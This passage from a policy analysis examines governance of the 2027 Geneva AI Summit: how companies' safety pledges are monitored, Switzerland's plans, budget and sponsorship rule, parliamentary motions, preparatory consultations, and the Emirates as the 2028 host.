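| Who monitors | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
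| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The signatories | Hiroshima reporting framework | They know what they did | They can leave out failures |
| The host | None tracking progress between summits, according to Hickok and colleagues | It can ask every signatory and announce the answers | It wants signatories to attend, and may lose interest |
| Independent groups | METR's index of safety frameworks | They need no signatory's approval | They see mostly public evidence and cannot demand more |

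The British government's noncommittal answer about Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that host governments can be timid when they monitor companies. A government that wants a company's investment, or early access to its models, may not want to accuse the company of anything.

Hosts are better suited to a narrower job, such as checking whether companies have published what they promised. The 13 companies that signed New Delhi's usage pledge have until the Geneva summit to publish their findings. Swiss officials could ask each company for a link in April 2027, then publish the list on the opening day, with a blank beside any company that hadn't supplied one. This requires hardly any judgement, so companies would find it hard to call the process unfair. Independent researchers could then assess the quality of the reports.

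Self-reporting would still matter, because only the companies know how they produced their figures. Combining the three methods seems better than choosing one, and the nuclear summits partly combined them.

### What Switzerland has planned

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition and conference centre. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, describes an event for governments, international organisations, companies, researchers and civil society. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

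The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit on 12 August 2026. Gianotti, a physicist, ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. She will coordinate preparations, help shape the summit's direction, recruit senior participants and suggest possible outcomes. Her experience is relevant because CERN depends on long-term cooperation among its many member states. But she will work for one host on one summit, and her appointment does not create a lasting office.

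The main event should cost about 6 million francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). India reportedly spent a similar amount, roughly $7 million, on a far larger event. In the same announcement, the Council promises that sponsors' financial contributions will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes.

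The sponsorship rule addresses the complaint that summits have become trade shows, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it is followed. They would need to know who the sponsors are, how much each paid and what each received in return. The rule also covers only financial contributions and does not mention speaking slots or exhibition space. In July, digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes Switzerland's digital economy, described itself in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* as an official partner planning a major side event. A partner that contributes an event instead of money would seem to fall outside the rule.

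Sponsors may not need to influence the agenda. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, told a digitalswitzerland forum in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that he said innovation was mainly the job of business and research, and trust the job of the state. In July he had said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026)).

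Members of parliament have pushed for more. In October, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that members from every parliamentary group wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit. In a separate motion, Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues asked the government to use Geneva to start work on a binding international agreement to control severe risks. The government opposed the motion but shared some of the concerns behind it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

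The cross-party motion did better. The government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept it, according to Andrey (2026) in *Parldigi direkt*. Andrey, a Green member who helped bring the motion, wants Geneva to become the place where countries negotiate rules for the most dangerous AI, as Basel is for large banks. He also proposes that a Swiss cybersecurity institute test AI models independently. He is describing his own motion, and support for it does not commit the government to either idea. Still, independent testing would fill a gap in the Seoul commitments that a better-organised meeting could not.

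### Preparatory events and rules for taking part

The first preparatory event took place in Zurich on 1 April 2026. At the government's invitation, the ICT4Peace Foundation brought together about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society. It also asked for ideas online, telling contributors that their answers should focus on what organisers could implement and measure, and should help design credible ways to participate (ICT4Peace, 2026).

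Fifty-five people or groups had responded by the time the organisers wrote their report, 52 of them with substantive answers. The organisers submitted the report to a government consultation platform on 13 April, and it is public. But the roundtable and the written call both followed the Chatham House rule, under which nobody may reveal who said what, so readers cannot tell from ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event for the Geneva 2027* (2026) whether an idea came from a company, an official or a campaigner. Anonymity makes sense for a frank discussion, but less so for written submissions. The UN Dialogue published the submissions it received on its website.

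The government has since opened a programme called Road to Geneva, with consultations and events that other organisations run. One approved event, according to C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), was a day-long conference in November on how countries can avoid depending on American and Chinese AI. As with the side events before the Paris and New Delhi summits, approval gives organisers a label and some publicity, but no way to put their conclusions to the negotiators.

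At the UN Dialogue in July, Rösti called for genuinely multi-stakeholder processes on behalf of about 40 countries, and said that Switzerland would emphasise the inclusion of developing countries at its own summit (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). But neither the August announcement nor BAKOM's page explains how organisers will choose guests, whether they will publish drafts, or who will follow up on promises. The summit was still ten months away, so the organisers still had time to settle these matters.

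Hickok and colleagues worry that without dedicated help, fewer people from developing countries will come to Geneva. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* says the summit will run alongside AI for Good, the annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency, so combining trips might reduce the cost a little. The timing also fits the Oxford memo's advice to coordinate schedules with the UN. A small delegation would still face a separate trip to New York for the second UN Dialogue only a month earlier.

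### The United Arab Emirates in 2028

President Guy Parmelin offered Geneva as the next venue in February 2026 and said that Switzerland looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which would host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). By July, Velasco and colleagues were treating the 2028 host as announced. Hickok and colleagues wrote in March that the Emirates had also announced it would co-host in 2027, but that this was unconfirmed. The Swiss announcements of August do not mention a co-host.

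Early notice gives the Emirates two years to prepare and tells the Swiss who will take over from them. Switzerland could set a deadline in Geneva that falls at the 2028 summit and ask the Emirates now to put the results on the programme. That would avoid the problem Seoul had with Paris. The Emirates also has its own interest in the Seoul pledge. G42, an Emirati company, published a safety framework, but Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had not published one by December 2025. A host might be reluctant to present that record at its own summit.

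### Which weaknesses the plans would repair

| Weakness | Proposed repair | Swiss plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each host can drop the last one's priorities | Troika and a roadmap over several years | Cooperation with India and the Emirates, with no announced roadmap |
| Public input has no clear route to the text | Shared sessions and a defined procedure | Open consultations, with no route in the August announcements |
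| No official body follows up on pledges | Secretariat, interim meetings and outside tracking | None in the August announcements |
| Work on frontier AI gets lost in a large event | A separate first track | Safe use is part of one of the two priorities |
| Business interests may shape the summit | Civil society in the same rooms | The sponsorship rule |
| Poorer countries have little influence | A broad second track, or support for taking part in shared sessions | Inclusion of developing countries as a theme |

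None of these plans deals with the wording of the promises. A secretariat that tracked a promise to "work to foster shared understanding" might never be able to tell whether anyone had kept it. Someone would have to apply a test like the five questions before governments and companies sign, when they can still add a date or name someone to check compliance. The host is in the best position to do this because it usually manages the drafting, but fewer governments and companies may sign a stricter text.

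The plans also leave companies in control of most of the evidence. Partnership on AI or a secretariat could ask Larkfield AI how it tested a model, but neither could make the company answer. Andrey's testing institute might help if developers gave it access, which would probably require a law or a contract.

Nobody has proposed a penalty for a signatory that ignores its pledge. A host could impose a small one by keeping any company that has missed a deadline off the main stage. The hosts in Geneva could do this without a treaty or a larger budget, but a government hoping to attract AI investment will probably not want to turn away a major developer.
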